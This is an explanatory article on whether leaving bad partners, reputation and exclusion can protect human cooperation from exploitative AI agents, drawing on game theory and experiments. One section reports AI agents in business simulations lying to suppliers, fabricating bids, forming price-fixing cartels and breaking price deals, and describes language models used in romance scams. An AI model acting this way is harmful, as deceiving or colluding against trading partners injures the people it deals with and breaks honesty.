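# Can Partner Choice, Gossip and Exclusion Protect Human Cooperation from Exploitative AI Agents?

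## What are partner choice, gossip and exclusion meant to prevent?

Cooperation is open to cheating, because anyone who can take its benefits without contributing does better than those who contribute. People defend themselves in three main ways. They choose whom to deal with and leave partners who treat them badly (partner choice). They share information and judgements about absent people (gossip). Groups also refuse to let someone take part or share in the benefits (exclusion, or ostracism). Biologists, psychologists and economists have studied these defences for decades, mostly in people and sometimes in other animals. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, now bargain, trade and hold long conversations with people, and some of them gain at the expense of those they deal with. It is an open question whether the same defences work against such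 agents.

A hunter named Cephu faced partner choice, gossip and exclusion in a single evening. In the 1950s he camped with a band of Mbuti, forest people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The men joined their nets in a long semicircle, women and children drove game towards them, and everyone got a share of the catch. One day Cephu, who had caught nothing, slipped ahead and set his net in front of the others' to catch the first fleeing animals. The others caught him before he could pull back. By the time he reached camp, people were already criticising his deceit, his treatment of his relatives and his habit of camping apart. Two senior men threatened to abandon the camp. When Cephu protested that he was a chief and deserved a better place in the line, one of them replied that a chief had his own band and could go and hunt with it elsewhere. Cephu's four or five families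 were too few to hunt well alone. He apologised and offered up the meat, and the others emptied his family's cooking pots. Later that night he was singing with everyone else.

### Why cheating pays

The donation game is the simplest model of the temptation Cephu faced. One player, the donor, chooses whether to give another player a benefit b at a cost c to themselves. The benefit is larger than the cost, and the cost is above zero. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) is one of many studies that still build on this game. Suppose two players choose at the same time whether to help each other, with b at 3 and c at 1. If both help, each gets 2, and if neither helps, both get nothing. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3.

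That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each does better by defecting, whatever the other does (Raihani and Bshary, 2015, *Why humans might help strangers*). Here a defector gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner helps, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner doesn't.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) applies the same arithmetic to a whole population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose five of ten individuals always help and five never do, with b still 3 and c still 1. A defector can meet five helpers among the other nine and averages about 1.67 per meeting. A helper can meet only four, loses 1 every time, and averages about 0.33. If successful behaviour spreads, by inheritance or imitation, the helpers dwindle and then vanish. Selection therefore makes the population steadily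 worse off, since ten helpers would average 2 each and ten defectors would get nothing.

Many human undertakings involve more than two people, and for these researchers use the public goods game. In the version that *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes, each of four players starts with 20 units of money and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each of them put in. A unit in the pot therefore becomes 1.6 units for the group but only 0.4 for the player who gave it. If each player either gives everything or gives nothing, the payoffs come out like this:

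| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A free rider is someone who takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing. The first player to free ride goes from 32 units to 44 and reduces the other three to 24 each. Each player who stops contributing after that also ends up with 12 units more than if they had continued, and once two players have stopped, the remaining contributors have less than the 20 they started with. In the bottom row of the table, nobody contributes and everyone has 20 instead of the 32 they could have had.

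People do not follow this logic at first. Raihani and Bshary note that people often cooperate in the laboratory even with anonymous strangers they will not meet again. But cooperation tends to decline over time. In the public goods experiment that *Justine Effect* reports, average contributions fell from 10.98 Czech crowns in the first round to 2.98 in the sixth. When players could fine one another, contributions began at about the same level and rose slightly.

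### Leaving a cheat and punishing a cheat

Fines are a form of what researchers call partner control, in which the victim stays in the relationship and tries to change the partner's behavior through punishment, reward or retaliation. According to *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, early models of cooperation paired agents at random and kept them together, so a cheated agent could only respond by defecting too. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this sort, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. By Nowak's rule, such reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if the chance of meeting the same partner again exceeds c/b, which is one in three with the numbers above. Even then, a single accidental defection can set off a long run of retaliation between tit-for-tat players.

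Partner choice changes who the partner is. The Mbuti used partner control when they emptied Cephu's cooking pots, and the men who said they would abandon the camp were threatening partner choice. Which of the two a victim uses depends a good deal on whether other partners are available. *Helping in humans and other animals* (Bshary and Raihani, 2017) describes reef fish that visit a smaller fish, the cleaner wrasse, which eats their parasites. The wrasse prefers their mucus and sometimes cheats by taking a bite of it. Visitors that can reach only one cleaning station chase the cheat, while those that can reach several swim off to another.

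The terms are not quite settled. Bshary and Raihani use "partner control" for any response that lowers a cheat's payoff, including leaving. *Biological trade and markets* similarly notes that desertion disciplines the deserted partner, which is part of why the threat to Cephu worked. But unlike punishment, which achieves little unless the cheat reforms, leaving can protect the victim even if the cheat never changes.

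Punishment and partner choice also seem to draw on different judgements. In Martin and Cushman's (2015) *To Punish or to Leave*, students played a game in which one of them split four dollars by rolling one of two dice. The selfish die gave the roller everything two times in three and an even split otherwise; the fair die reversed those odds. A well-meaning roller could thus leave the other player with nothing by bad luck. Among 31 players who could then add to or subtract from the roller's takings, 14 responded to the choice of die and 14 to the result. Among another 31 who could stay with the roller or switch to a new one, 24 responded to the choice of die and only 8 to the result. Martin and Cushman argue that intentions are the better guide to what a partner will do next, while punishment serves to teach, which it can do even after an accident. The groups were small and all students,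 so the exact proportions should not be given much weight, but the contrast is large. In a pilot with two rounds, players hardly punished or rewarded at all because they expected a punished partner to take revenge in the next round, a risk that players avoid if they can leave.

Partner choice has a drawback even where nobody cheats. In the model of *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, the freedom to switch partners usually raises the help that others can see and lowers the help that nobody sees, because a partner who is easy to replace is less worth protecting.

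### Assortment

Partner choice, gossip and exclusion all protect cooperation by making cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Biologists call this assortment. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* that assortment is the most basic requirement for altruism to evolve, and that the rival theories of kinship, reciprocity and group competition all depend on it.

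Their argument separates what players get from their own act from what they get from the company they keep. In a public goods game with N players, let each contribution cost c and add b to the pot. A contributor gets back b/N from their own contribution, less the cost c, plus b/N for every contributor among their partners. A free rider gets only that last part. Write e_C for the average number of contributors among a contributor's partners, and e_D for the average number among a free rider's. Contributors then do better across the population when

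e_C − e_D > cN/b − 1.

In the four-player game above, a contribution costs 20 and adds 32, so the right-hand side is 1.5. Contributors must therefore have, on average, 1.5 more contributors among their three partners than free riders do. If groups form at random, the two averages are equal and contributors earn less than free riders. The difference rises to three if contributors meet only contributors and free riders meet only free riders, which is well above 1.5, so contributors earn more.

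Suppose individuals meet in pairs, and a share r of everyone's encounters is with their own kind while the rest are random. In a population of cooperators, each earns b − c per encounter. A rare defector averages (1 − r)b, because it earns b in its random encounters and nothing when it meets other defectors. Cooperation therefore persists when r is greater than c/b, as *Evolution of Cooperation* shows. The cooperators need not be relatives, because partner choice can also bring them together.

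Each of the three defences increases the sorting. Cooperators who leave cheats and stay with helpful partners will, over time, have a larger share of their encounters with helpful people. Gossip lets others learn about a cheat without being cheated themselves, and it makes possible indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who are known to have helped others. Exclusion removes the cheat from a group in one step. In the four-player game, if the three contributors expel the free rider and play on with the same multiplier, each contributor's payoff rises from 24 back to 32. The free rider's payoff falls from 44 to 20, the amount that someone who takes no part keeps. This is the free rider's outside option, and the better it is, the less exclusion hurts.

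The sorting is not automatic, though, because free riders also prefer contributors as partners. The freedom to leave, which was supposed to protect victims, also lets a cheat take a newcomer's help and move on before anyone responds (defect-and-run).

### What counts as an exploitative agent

In the models, a cheat is any player, whether a hunter or a program, that accepts the benefits of cooperation and gives too little in return. An exploitative agent is therefore an AI agent that gains at its partners' expense, whether or not its controller (the person or organisation that runs it and receives its gains) designed it to do so. Driving a hard bargain does not by itself make an agent exploitative, because both sides may still end up better off, but inventing a rival offer to lower the price does.

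Some agents exploit people because their controllers built them to do so. In romance-baiting scams, for example, a friendly stranger spends weeks building trust by text message and then steers the victim into a fraudulent investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from these operations and found that they were already using language models widely. They also ran a week-long test in which 22 people each chatted with a human operator and an AI agent, believing that both were human. Participants complied with the agent's requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample was small, but the scam's design matters more here, because the weeks of kindness serve to make the final defection possible.

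Other agents begin to exploit their partners while pursuing an ordinary goal. Andon Labs, which tests how AI models run businesses, puts them in charge of simulated vending machines. In June 2026 the company reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a competing distributor's lower quote, and that in other business simulations it had formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A cartel is itself cooperation among sellers at the buyers' expense, so whether an agent counts as a cheat can depend on which partner one asks. In a later test, three models competed for a simulated year and could email one another. They began to coordinate their prices, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Anthropic's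 Claude Opus 5, also in the test, fabricated supplier bids. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation does not prove that the model would act this way in a live business, but it does show that an agent can start cheating when its task is merely to run a profitable shop.

An agent that is only bad at its job belongs in neither group. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model now long superseded, run a small shop in the company's office for about a month with instructions to make a profit, and recorded "the curious ways that it failed". Such incompetence tends to hurt the agent's own side. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents negotiate for buyers and sellers over 100 real products and found that stronger models could get their users better deals. The weak negotiator's controller loses money through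 what *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), summarizing research on such bargaining, calls "overspending and unreasonable transactions".

A partner can find it hard to tell a clumsy agent from an exploitative one, because a buyer whose order never arrives loses the same amount whether the seller's agent lost the order or never meant to send it. One workable test is to check whom the mistakes harm. A clumsy agent's mistakes should harm its controller about as often as its partners. If the mistakes keep favouring the controller, the agent is exploitative, whatever anyone intended. This test needs a record of many dealings, which a single partner seldom has. The students who chose partners by their intentions could see which die the other player had picked, so their task was easier than that of someone dealing with an AI agent.

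Partner choice, gossip and exclusion depend on five conditions in a mixed population, where people and AI agents interact and may choose one another as partners. People must be able to recognise cheats, and the information that circulates about cheats must be true. Exclusion must leave the cheat worse off, better partners must exist, and those who exclude the cheat must be able to bear any losses that result.

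## Does the freedom to leave a bad partner protect cooperation?

Leaving a cheat requires only a memory of what the partner has just done, not gossip or agreement with anyone else. To isolate how much protection this gives, theorists have studied populations in which nobody knows a newcomer's past. These conditions favor defect-and-run, because new partners can't tell a cheat from anyone else. In most of these models, the freedom to leave still helps cooperation. How much it helps, and what cooperators have to give up for it, depends on how much time a cheat loses between victims.

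### Roving free riders

In *The evolution of cooperation in mobile organisms* (1993), the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar studied free riders who escape tit-for-tat's retaliation by continually moving on. According to Aktipis's *Principles of cooperation across systems* (2015), Enquist and Leimar concluded that mobility restricts cooperation and that mobile organisms need some further defence against free riders. In their model, though, defectors did better than cooperators only when new partners were easy to find.

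A short calculation shows why the search matters so much. A rover meets a cooperator, takes the benefit b, gives nothing and leaves. Finding the next victim takes s rounds, during which the rover earns nothing, so it collects b once every 1 + s rounds. Two cooperators who stay together each earn b − c in every round. Cooperating is therefore the better policy when

b − c > b/(1 + s), which is the same as s > c/(b − c).

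The smaller the gain from cooperation, the longer a rover can search for victims and still profit. With b at 3 and c at 1, half a round of searching is enough to make roving unprofitable. With b at 1.5, the search has to take more than two rounds, and with b at 1.1, more than ten.

The calculation assumes that cooperative partnerships last forever, but people move away or die, and then the cooperator has to search too. If partnerships last L rounds on average, a cooperator earns L(b − c) over every L + s rounds. With b at 1.5, c at 1 and L at 10, the search must take about 2.9 rounds, instead of 2, to stop roving from earning more than cooperating. If partnerships in this example last three rounds or fewer, no search is long enough, because cooperators have to search nearly as often as rovers.

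### Making newcomers wait

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where finding a new partner takes no time. Players meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma round after round. After each round, either player can leave. If both want to stay, the partnership continues with probability δ and otherwise ends by chance. Anyone without a partner gets a new one at random before the next round and learns nothing about what that person did before.

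In this world, no equilibrium exists in which everyone cooperates from the first round of every partnership. An equilibrium here is a population in which no single player could earn more by switching to another strategy. If everyone cooperated from the start, each would earn b − c a round. A player who defected in the first round of every partnership and then left would earn b a round, the highest payoff in the game, and would be gone before any victim could respond, however harshly. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium when partners cannot leave and are likely enough to meet again, but because it cooperates in the first round, it stops being an equilibrium once players can leave.

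The remedy is to make newcomers wait for cooperation. Both partners withhold help for the first k rounds, then cooperate, and leave if the other ever defects after that. Graser and colleagues follow earlier work in calling these opening rounds a "trust-building phase", although they concede that the label is awkward, since trust builds because both players stay, not because both defect. A rover who wants to cheat such a partner must first go through k rounds with no payoff, and chance may end the partnership before those rounds are over.

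How long does the wait have to be? A partnership reaches its second round with probability δ, its third with probability δ², and so on. A rover therefore spends 1 + δ + … + δ^k rounds on each new partner, on average, and gets as far as the theft with probability δ^k. Its average earnings are δ^k × b divided by that sum. For cooperators, a share δ^k of all rounds falls after the opening phase, so they average δ^k × (b − c). The factor δ^k appears on both sides and cancels, and cooperation holds when

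1 + δ + … + δ^k ≥ b/(b − c).

Take b at 1.5, c at 1 and δ at 0.9. The right-hand side is 3, and the averages per round come out as follows:

| Withheld rounds (k) | 1 + δ + … + δ^k | A cooperator averages | A rover averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

An opening phase of three rounds is long enough, but two rounds fall just short. Theorem 4 of an earlier working paper of the same title, by Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), gives the general result. With c set to 1, an opening phase of k rounds gives an equilibrium if b is at least (1 − δ^(k+1))/(δ − δ^(k+1)), which is the condition above rearranged. At δ = 0.9, b must be at least 1.59 for two rounds and 1.41 for three, and here it is 1.5. The theorem also shows that if b is too low for an opening phase of k rounds, every equilibrium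 begins with at least k + 1 rounds of defection, so no cleverer rule for responding to cheats would let cooperation start sooner.

The proof also shows that a player gains nothing by deviating in other ways. Someone who leaves during the opening phase never reaches the profitable rounds. Someone who helps too early incurs the cost c and loses the partner, whose strategy is to leave anyone who departs from the pattern.

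This protection lowers honest players' payoffs. In the example, their average falls from 0.50 to 0.36 a round, a loss of 27%, even though nobody is cheating. The loss is smaller where cooperation is more productive. With b at 3, one withheld round is enough, and the loss is 10%. The protection also depends on partnerships being likely to last. If δ is no higher than c/b, even an endless opening phase would not deter the rover. Nowak's rule sets the same limit for tit-for-tat. Dues that newcomers pay on joining a group work in a similar way, because they also make each fresh start less profitable.

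### How cooperation collapses and comes back

A sufficiently long opening phase keeps rovers out, but it does not make cooperation permanent. In a population where everyone would leave at the first defection, nobody defects after the opening phase, so nobody needs to leave. A player who has lost the readiness to leave then earns exactly as much as everyone else, so selection does not remove such players and their number drifts by chance. In a population of N, the descendants of one such player eventually take over with probability 1/N. A player who always defects can then exploit partners who never leave, and cooperation collapses. Graser and colleagues prove that every cooperative equilibrium in their model has this weakness. Tit-for-tat has it too where leaving is impossible, because unconditional cooperators can drift in among tit-for-tat players. The option to leave therefore does not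 prevent the loss of vigilance where cheats are rare.

The option to leave does change how quickly cooperation recovers. In a population where everyone always defects, a player who defects and then leaves also earns nothing, so this strategy can spread by chance. If it does, a new type of player can gain a foothold. This type defects in the first round, stays, and cooperates from then on if its partner has stayed too. It loses nothing against the others, because they leave before it would cooperate. When two of the new type meet, both stay and start cooperating in the second round. This route out of universal defection works for any value of δ, whereas the route available without the option to leave requires fairly durable partnerships.

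To see how these effects balance, Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players whose strategies mutated and spread according to their success. They varied b from 1 to 6, with c at 1, and δ from 0.01 to 0.95, and ran each combination with and without the option to leave. Cooperation was never lower with the option, and its average across all combinations was 42% higher in relative terms. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact figure, because a different upper limit for b would have changed it. Even at the most favourable combination of b and δ, cooperation averaged only 78.5%, since every population went through collapses and recoveries. Still, the simulations count against the gloomier reading of the defect-and-run argument, because the freedom to leave increases the cooperation that evolves even though it rules out full cooperation from the first round.

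Part of the increase comes from assortment, which arises here even though no one knows anyone else's record. When a partner defects after one opening round, a cooperator can either leave or stay and defect for as long as the partnership lasts. Graser and colleagues illustrate the difference with b at 3, c at 1 and δ at 0.8. Their formulas imply that if half of those looking for a partner always defect, cooperators who leave defectors spend 74% of their rounds with one another, while defectors spend only 26% of theirs with cooperators. The cooperators average 1.06 a round and the defectors 0.35. If cooperators stay and defect instead, there is no such sorting and their lead is smaller, with averages of 0.72 for cooperators and 0.24 for defectors.

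When cheats are rare, the comparison reverses, and a lone defector does better among players who leave than among players who stay and retaliate. Among players who retaliate, it can cheat only once per partnership and is then left with a partner who gives nothing, so it averages 0.48 a round. Among players who leave, it can cheat someone else two rounds later, and it averages 1.33. That is still less than the 1.60 that cooperators earn, but the margin is much smaller.

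Leaving is still almost always better for the individual victim. With these numbers, staying and retaliating is better only if more than 91% of those looking for a partner are unconditional defectors, and by then the cooperators are losing anyway. But while leaving protects the victim from further harm, it puts the next person the cheat meets at risk, because it returns the cheat to the pool of available partners, and in a model without gossip nobody can warn the others.

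### Walking away without asking why

Players in Graser and colleagues' simulations can have quite complicated strategies, but Aktipis studied a very simple one. Her "Walk Away" agents always cooperate, and their only rule is to leave after a partner defects. They keep no record of anyone and cannot tell a defector from a cooperator in advance. After leaving, they move through a simulated space until they meet someone new. They outperformed tit-for-tat players, defectors and the other strategies she included.

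Cooperation can last in Aktipis's model, despite the earlier result that cooperation from the first round can't, because a defector whose partner has left must find another one before it can cheat again, while cooperators who have found each other stay together. She reports that defectors came out ahead only when search costs were low. Enquist and Leimar had found the same pattern but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. Aktipis attributes the disagreement partly to how the models end partnerships. Hers last until someone leaves or something disrupts the pair, whereas Enquist and Leimar also broke up every pair after a maximum time. That forces cooperators to search again even when neither would have left, and a small L had the same effect in the calculation above.

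The rule also works in groups. *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011) describes a later version of the model in which agents play a public goods game and leave groups that give them too low a return. Cooperators had the advantage when they had little tolerance for defectors. In Aktipis's summary, they had to be unwilling to stay in groups where more than half the members defected. At first, agents moved often among many small, short-lived groups. As cooperators spread, movement fell and the groups became large and stable. Readiness to leave can thus help produce a stable population, although an observer who saw only the later stage might conclude that leaving played no part.

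People are less free to leave than these agents. Aktipis points out that people stay with bad partners because they have emotional bonds, have already invested in the relationship, fear punishment or have nowhere better to go. Her models also don't establish how much exploitation someone should tolerate before leaving. A person who left after a single disappointing round would lose many good partnerships.

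### What people do when they can leave

The best-known experiment on the subject gave participants more information than any of these models allow. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) recruited people online and placed them in networks. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reuses the data and describes the design in detail. The groups averaged 20 people, and at the start a random 20% of the possible links existed. In each round a participant either paid 50 points per neighbour, so that each neighbour received 100, or paid nothing. Participants had to treat all their neighbours the same way, so a cooperator could punish one defecting neighbour only by defecting against everyone, unless they could cut the link. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

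People in the fixed networks could never change their links. After each round, the experimenters picked 10% of all pairs in the slowly changing networks and 30% in the fast ones. They told one member of each chosen pair what the other had done in the last round and let that person cut the link, or form one if none existed. Cooperation declined over time in the fixed and slow networks but stayed high in the fast ones. People in the fast networks tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators, so cooperating brought in better neighbours.

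Jordan and colleagues suggest a second reason why the fast networks did well. Cooperating in a fast network may attract new partners, which gives someone surrounded by defectors a reason to start cooperating that is largely missing in a fixed network. Something similar seems to hold outside such games. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, studied 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan, and found that those who thought others could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. This is a correlation, because the study measured how people saw their own social world. The experimenters also tried to vary how easily people could switch partners within the game, but this mattered less than how they saw their social world.

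It remains unclear how quickly people must be able to change partners to protect cooperation. In Wang, Suri and Watts's *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, people in groups of 24 could propose and delete links to players they chose, and even fairly slow updating had large effects. But the slow condition of the 2011 experiment did not help. One plausible explanation is that each opportunity to change partners is more valuable when people can choose whom to approach than when they can only reconsider one randomly selected person.

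Participants in the 2011 experiment learned a candidate's last move before deciding on the link, so the result does not show that people can protect themselves against cheats they know nothing about. That information seems to matter a lot. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014), in *Know Thy Neighbor*, found that people in changeable networks cooperated almost fully when they could see potential partners' actions for free. Cooperation fell when the information cost about half of the gain from cooperating with a cooperator, and fell further when it cost nearly all of it.

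An experiment in Zurich came closer to the models' assumption. In *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, Efferson, Roca and colleagues (2016) put participants on a grid of 144 cells for 100 periods, with 35 people in one session and 31 in another. In each period, players could ask to move to an empty cell, and then played a public goods game with whoever occupied the eight cells around them. They knew their own earnings and how many neighbours they had, but they could not identify one another and knew nothing about the people they would find elsewhere. In two control sessions, the experimenters repeated the same patterns of occupied cells with other participants, but assigned them to those cells at random in every period.

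People who could choose their location cooperated significantly more, in about 41% of their decisions. Cooperators and defectors moved about equally often, in 32% and 30% of periods. Cooperators tended to leave neighbourhoods with few cooperators, whereas defectors' moves had no clear connection with how cooperative their neighbours were. Moving away also seems to have kept people willing to cooperate. Among players who had just cooperated and asked to move, 78% wanted to cooperate again if the move succeeded, but only 48% if they had to stay.

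This sorting was enough to remove the penalty for cooperating. In the second half of the control sessions, cooperators earned less than defectors by 28% of a player's initial stake. In the second half of the sessions with free movement, the difference was practically zero. But cooperators never came out ahead, and the result was a lasting mixture of cooperation and defection. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since players lost no points by moving and newcomers were unknown. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because there were only two sessions of each kind.

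Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also had people play on a grid, but found that movement had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed and then dissolved within a few rounds, as those at the edges grew tired of being cheated. The range of movement may explain part of the difference from Efferson and colleagues' result. Their players could jump up to four cells in any direction, far enough to leave a bad neighbourhood, whereas a cooperator who can move only a short way may end up next to the same defectors.

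### When the rover is software

Cephu would have had to find another band that would take him in, but an AI agent that has just cheated someone can open its next conversation within seconds. With s close to zero, the condition s > c/(b − c) fails for every b and c, so cooperators who used to be safe because searching takes time lose that protection. The threshold for the opening phase stays the same, because Graser and colleagues already assume that a new partner is available at once. But people who could safely help a stranger straight away would now need an opening phase too, in which they withhold help. In the example with b at 1.5, they would give up 27% of the gains from cooperation by doing so.

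Some experimental evidence suggests that quick re-attachment does harm, although it comes from people. In *Quality Versus Quantity of Social Ties in Experimental Cooperative Networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues varied how fast links could change in 90 networks with 1,529 participants. Cooperation was highest at intermediate speeds. People kept their ties to defectors when links changed too slowly. When links changed too fast, defectors re-attached themselves more quickly than cooperators could cut ties with them, and the cooperators began to defect in response. The imbalance would presumably be worse if agents attached at software speed while people noticed and left at their own pace.

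Software can also reduce what a cheater loses by waiting. The opening phase deters a rover because it uses up rounds that the rover could have spent cheating somebody else. A person has to wait, but an agent can keep many conversations open and turn to the people who are ready to pay. The romance-baiting scams that Gressel and colleagues studied depend on this patience, which costs much less with a language model than with a human operator.

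Suppose that a withheld round uses only a fraction of the capacity that an agent needs for a round of helping or cheating. The controller compares what the agent would earn per unit of capacity by roving and by cooperating. With b at 1.5, c at 1 and δ at 0.9, three withheld rounds are enough if waiting uses as much capacity as acting. If it uses half as much, the opening phase must last five rounds, and if it uses a tenth, thirteen. If waiting uses no capacity, no opening phase is long enough. The people on the other side go without help for the whole wait, however little capacity the agent uses. After thirteen withheld rounds, only about a quarter of the gains from cooperation would be left to them, since most partnerships would have ended before anyone helped.

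Running many copies does not by itself make cheating the better policy. If each copy can deal with one partner at a time, a thousand copies earn a thousand times as much as one, whether they rove or cooperate. The policy that is better for one copy is therefore better for all of them.

An unlimited supply of copies could even make roving less attractive. A rover gains from abandoning a partner because that frees it for the next victim. A controller with spare copies can send another one to the next partner and keep the first partnership going. Cheating then brings in b once and ends a partnership that would have yielded b − c in every further round, so cooperating is better whenever δ is above c/b, which is two-thirds in the example. The danger is greatest where agents lose little by waiting but can do only a limited amount of profitable work, since each partner they drop makes room for another.

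All of this assumes that the controller could earn b − c by dealing honestly. A fraudster whose agent has nothing to offer gives up no honest income by cheating, so neither slow search nor a long opening phase can make cooperation the better option. Each victim can then limit their loss by leaving, but the number of copies determines the number of victims.

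## How does reputation protect people from cheats they have never met?

Reputation can protect a cheat's next partner, whereas leaving the cheat does not. People who know a cheat's record can refuse to help at the first meeting, without making every honest newcomer wait for help. Reputation also makes indirect reciprocity possible, in which someone who helps one person can be rewarded by another.

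### Keeping score

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated players who are repeatedly paired at random as donor and recipient in the donation game. Everyone starts with an image score of zero. Helping raises the donor's score by one, refusing lowers it by one, and receiving help leaves the recipient's score unchanged. Each player has a threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. The same two players rarely meet again, so nobody can repay or retaliate directly. Players leave offspring in proportion to their earnings.

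In one simulation run, 100 players each had an average of 2.5 interactions per lifetime, and receiving help gained a player ten times what giving it lost the helper. After 166 generations, the only strategy left was to help anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

A simplified version of the model shows how much people need to know about one another. A player's record is now good if they helped the last time they were the donor, and bad if they refused. Discriminators know a recipient's record with probability q. They refuse recipients they know have bad records and help everyone else.

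Among discriminators, someone with a good record gets b at every turn as recipient. Someone with a bad record gets b only from donors who don't know about it, which averages (1 − q)b. A good record is therefore worth qb per turn as recipient, and keeping it costs c per turn as donor. Over a long life the two roles come up equally often, so helping is the better policy when

qb > c, which is the same as q > c/b.

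With b at 5 and c at 1, helping earns more than defecting only if donors know more than one record in five. A helper earns 4 for each pair of turns, one as donor and one as recipient. A defector earns 5(1 − q), which is 4.5 if donors know a tenth of all records, 4 if they know a fifth, and 2.5 if they know half. The rule for tit-for-tat has the same form, but uses the chance of meeting the same partner again instead of the chance of knowing a stranger's record.

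Reputation also works only if players live long enough. Newcomers start with a clean record, so a defector profits until someone sees it refuse to help. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds per lifetime must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where each player is the donor in about half of the rounds. With b at 5 and c at 1, the threshold is 1.5 rounds if donors know every record, 2.3 if they know half, and 9 if they know a quarter.

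A good record also benefits its holder only if enough donors take it into account. People who help everyone or nobody ignore it. If discriminators make up a share x of the population and lives are long, helping leaves the helper better off only when xqb is greater than c. With q at one half, discriminators must make up at least 40% of the population, and below that share defectors take over.

The chance of knowing someone's record tends to fall as a population grows. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each interaction, regardless of population size. Strategies willing to help a newcomer accounted for 90% of the total in populations of 20, 47% in populations of 50, and 18% in populations of 100. Cephu's band was small enough for news of his trick to reach the camp before he did. An AI agent that deals with thousands of people in separate private conversations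 has no onlookers. Others can learn how it behaved only if its victims tell them or the platform's operator publishes a record.

Indirect reciprocity can be weakened in the same way as the readiness to leave, as people who help everyone drift in among the discriminators. Nowak and Sigmund found that frequent small invasions by defectors can prevent this. Suppose that b is 5 and c is 1, that everyone knows every record, and that a lifetime has two rounds in which each player both gives and receives. If discriminators make up more than 40% of the population, defectors cannot get in. If they make up less than 25%, defectors take over. Between these figures, defectors spread for a while at the expense of the indiscriminate helpers and then die out, leaving more discriminators than before. Frequent invasions therefore keep the share of discriminators from falling too low, and defectors succeed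 only if invasions are rare enough for that share to drift below 25% between them.

### When refusing a cheat looks like cheating

Image scoring has a serious flaw. Observers count only whether someone helped or refused, so they cannot tell a cheat from someone who refuses to help a cheat. The person who refuses therefore loses their good record. The next discriminator they meet, who helps only people with good records, then turns them down and loses a good record too.

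The condition q > c/b makes the flaw worse. Under image scoring, an act of help costs c and earns a good record worth qb, whoever receives it. Whenever helping honest people brings a net gain, helping cheats does too. With b at 5, c at 1 and q at one half, refusing a cheat saves 1 and forfeits 2.5 on average. The full-information version of Nowak and Sigmund's equations gives the same result for the whole population. As long as helping brings a net gain and some defectors are present, people who help everyone earn more than the discriminators who keep the defectors in check.

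Honest mistakes do further damage. Suppose everyone is a discriminator and knows every record, but 5% of intended help fails by accident. In each round, only people with good records get help, and only people who give help have good records in the next round. The share of people with good records therefore shrinks by 5% every round. After 14 rounds, more than half the population has a bad record, although nobody tried to cheat. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once such errors occurred.

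The remedy is to judge an act partly by who was on the receiving end. In this literature, a social norm is a rule for updating a donor's reputation after each act. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, compare four such norms. Each entry below is the reputation that the donor has afterwards:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
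|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone in good standing | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses someone in good standing | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps someone in bad standing | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses someone in bad standing | bad | good | good | bad |

Under both simple standing and stern judging, observers approve of a person who refuses to help a cheat. If the person helps the cheat, observers still approve under simple standing but disapprove under stern judging. Under shunning, a donor who meets someone in bad standing loses their good reputation whether or not they help.

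The theorists Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all the norms that take account of the donor's act and both people's reputations, and found eight that can maintain cooperation. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) describes what these "leading eight" have in common. People in good standing keep it when they help others in good standing or refuse to help someone in bad standing. They lose it when they refuse to help someone in good standing. People in bad standing can recover by helping someone in good standing. The eight include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, which don't excuse people for refusing to help someone in bad standing.

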